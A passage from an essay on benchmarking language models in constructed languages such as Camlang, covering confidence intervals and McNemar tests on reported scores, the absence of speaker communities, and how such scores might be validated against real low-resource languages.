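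(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 22 correct answers out of 47, p is 0.468 and the formula gives (0.509 ± 0.148) / 1.082, or about 33% to 61%.

| System | Correct out of 47 | Score (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics student | 41 | 87.2 | 75–94 |
| GPT-5 or o3, text in prompt | 22 | 46.8 | 33–61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 40.4 | 28–55 |
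| o3, files | 13 | 27.7 | 17–42 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 25.5 | 15–40 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 21.3 | 12–35 |

Random guessing would score 16.7%, which lies inside the confidence intervals for GPT-4o and o4-mini. A benchmark would need about 380 questions, eight times as many as Camlang has, to measure a score near 50% to within about 5 points either way.

Overlapping intervals are a poor way to compare two systems that answered the same questions. McNemar's test is better because it uses only the questions that exactly one of the systems got right. If the systems are equally good, each of those questions is like a fair coin toss. Suppose the stronger system alone got b questions right and the weaker one alone got c. Then

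p = 2 × the probability of c or fewer heads in b + c tosses.

This is the exact version, which the software library described in *evalci* (2026) uses when the systems' results differ on fewer than 25 questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a slightly less strict variant.

McNemar's test requires each system's result on every question, and the Camlang paper gives only totals. *Let Androids Dream* (2025), a paper about interpreting images, had the same problem and used a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. That test is usually too cautious, since models tend to get the same questions right. Another option is to calculate McNemar's p-value for every number of shared correct answers that the totals allow. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-R1 by three questions. Even in the case most favourable to GPT-5, where it correctly answered every question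 that DeepSeek-R1 did and three more, the p-value is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25.

The table gives the possible range for six comparisons. The upper ends take into account that every system answered the question about the child correctly.

| Comparison | Correct answers | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 22 and 19 | 0.25 or more |
| o3 with text in prompt and o3 with files | 22 and 13 | 0.004 to 0.16 |
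| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | 19 and 10 | 0.004 to 0.12 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 22 and 10 | 0.0005 to 0.043 |
| Student and GPT-5 | 41 and 22 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-5 in English and GPT-5 in Camlang | 45 and 22 | Below 0.001 |

The student's lead over the models and the drop in scores from English to Camlang are significant however much the sets of correct answers overlap. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is significant at the usual 5% level when tested alone. But Liu and colleagues tested eight set-ups, which makes 28 possible pairs, and the lead might not remain significant after a correction for that many comparisons. The ranking of the reasoning models is unsettled, and so is the 19-point advantage that o3 gained from having the books in its prompt. Under the exact test, a gap must be at least six questions, or about 13 points, to be significant.

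The intervals reflect only the choice of questions, not how much a model's score would change on a second run, how another student would do, or how the same models would score in a different invented language. Camlang has a single grammar, whereas the test in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* covers nine with varied features.

### A language without speakers

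A more precise Camlang score would still measure performance in a language that nobody speaks. Hietaranta asks in *Constructed Languages and Translation* how anyone can know that a translation into a conlang is acceptable without native speakers to consult, and what qualifies a person to judge it. Camlang's makers translated the questions and checked one another's work against their own grammar book. They can settle whether a word ending is correct, but not whether a sentence sounds natural, rude or funny, because that depends on the habits of a community of speakers, which Camlang doesn't have.

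BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that volunteers contributed through GitHub, has attracted a broader version of this objection. Marmonier and colleagues describe its conlang translation task, which consists of puzzles that contributors took from linguistics olympiads, or modelled on them, and disguised by hand. A model gets sentences with translations and has to translate new ones without any explanation of the grammar.

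Kohavi and Weichselbraun (2025), in *Human Tests for Machine Models*, studied BIG-bench using linguistic anthropology, which examines how people use language in social life. They argue that contributors based tasks on lay ideas of language and intelligence, and that widespread assumptions about language therefore shape how people evaluate models. They criticize the benchmark as a whole. Applied to the conlang task, their criticism would be that the puzzles treat a language as a code, with words and rules for converting it into English. Speakers also use language to show respect, tell jokes, refer to shared history and signal where they come from, and a model could solve every puzzle without being able to do any of this.

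The point about lay ideas fits this task only loosely, because olympiad puzzles come from people who know linguistics well, and the contributors took care to preserve the languages' structure when they disguised them. But expertise in grammar does not supply the missing social life. Liu and colleagues, also trained in linguistics, chose not to invent a geography or culture for Camlang, and they acknowledge that their account of how its speakers would use it socially is underdeveloped. The test questions come from CommonsenseQA, so any everyday life they depict comes from an English benchmark.

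Many tests in natural languages also lack cultural content. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) warns that machine-translated tests often keep the original's sentence structure and cultural references while missing idioms and local knowledge. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found that researchers wrote most of the datasets it examined, and that only 8 of 51 benchmarks reported who their annotators were. The benchmarks with the most local content tend to cover few languages. A translated test in Yoruba therefore has some of Camlang's lack of cultural content, but it still tests a language that people speak, and those speakers can correct the test.

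An invented language can also have unusual properties that make its scores a poor guide to performance in other languages. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so each has many meanings. In most invented languages, models understand text better than they write it, but Jeong and colleagues found the reverse for Toki Pona. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when writing it and 34.5 when translating it into English. Someone who tested these models only in Toki Pona might conclude that they are generally worse at understanding a language than at writing it.

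### What a controlled test is for

Researchers who use artificial languages can reply that they want to measure whether a model can learn a language from a description, not how well it serves a community. For that purpose, it helps that these languages have no speakers whose writing could have reached the training data. Liu and colleagues compare the task to an adult learning a second language from a book, which is why they kept Camlang plausible as a human language. Marmonier and colleagues made a similar choice when they enciphered real languages and kept the translated examples that real grammar books contain.

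A high score in Camlang, a constructed language, is evidence that a model can apply a written grammar, which would matter to a linguist who has a grammar book and few texts. A health service choosing a model to answer questions in Wolof would learn little from that score. The service needs to know whether the model understands how patients describe symptoms, and only Wolof speakers can write and judge that test.

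Researchers often motivate their work with a larger claim, though. Marmonier and colleagues hope that better learning from explanations will benefit low-resource languages, which often have a grammar book but little text. Jeong and colleagues present conlangs as a way to study how models acquire such languages. Bafna and colleagues are more cautious and intend their disguised languages to supplement studies of real ones. They warn that relying on substitutes could erase features of already marginalised languages if nobody checks the results in the real languages. They also note that communities of speakers may have different goals from researchers.

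### Predicting performance in real languages

An evaluator could test whether scores in an invented language predict scores in real low-resource languages by giving the same models tests in both. Speakers of the real languages would write and judge new items for their tests. If the invented-language score is a useful guide, models that score higher on that test should also score higher on the others. The real languages would have to differ in grammar and family, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing any scores.

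A correlation between invented-language and real-language scores would not be enough to validate the invented-language test, because strong models do better on almost everything. The invented-language score would have to predict real-language results better than an ordinary English benchmark does. The evidence would be stronger still if a change that improved a model's invented-language score, such as a new way of prompting it with a dictionary, produced a similar improvement in the real languages.

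The comparison would also need many models. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Liu and colleagues tested only five models on Camlang.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model's rank on an invented language matches its rank on a real one. Some experiments have looked at a related question, whether practice on one kind of language helps with another, with mixed results. Šnajdr and colleagues' small model improved on Kalamang after practising translation in other languages with dictionaries and grammar passages. In Marmonier and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini's practice on enciphered French carried over poorly to unfamiliar grammar.

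A simple first step would be to run the 15 models from the 2026 olympiad study on Camlang, whose books are still private. The models already have scores on the olympiad puzzles, which use real, little-documented languages. A strong match between the two sets of scores would show that solving puzzles in real languages and applying Camlang's rules draw on similar abilities. It would not show how well the models serve speakers of the real languages, because the puzzles don't test everyday use.
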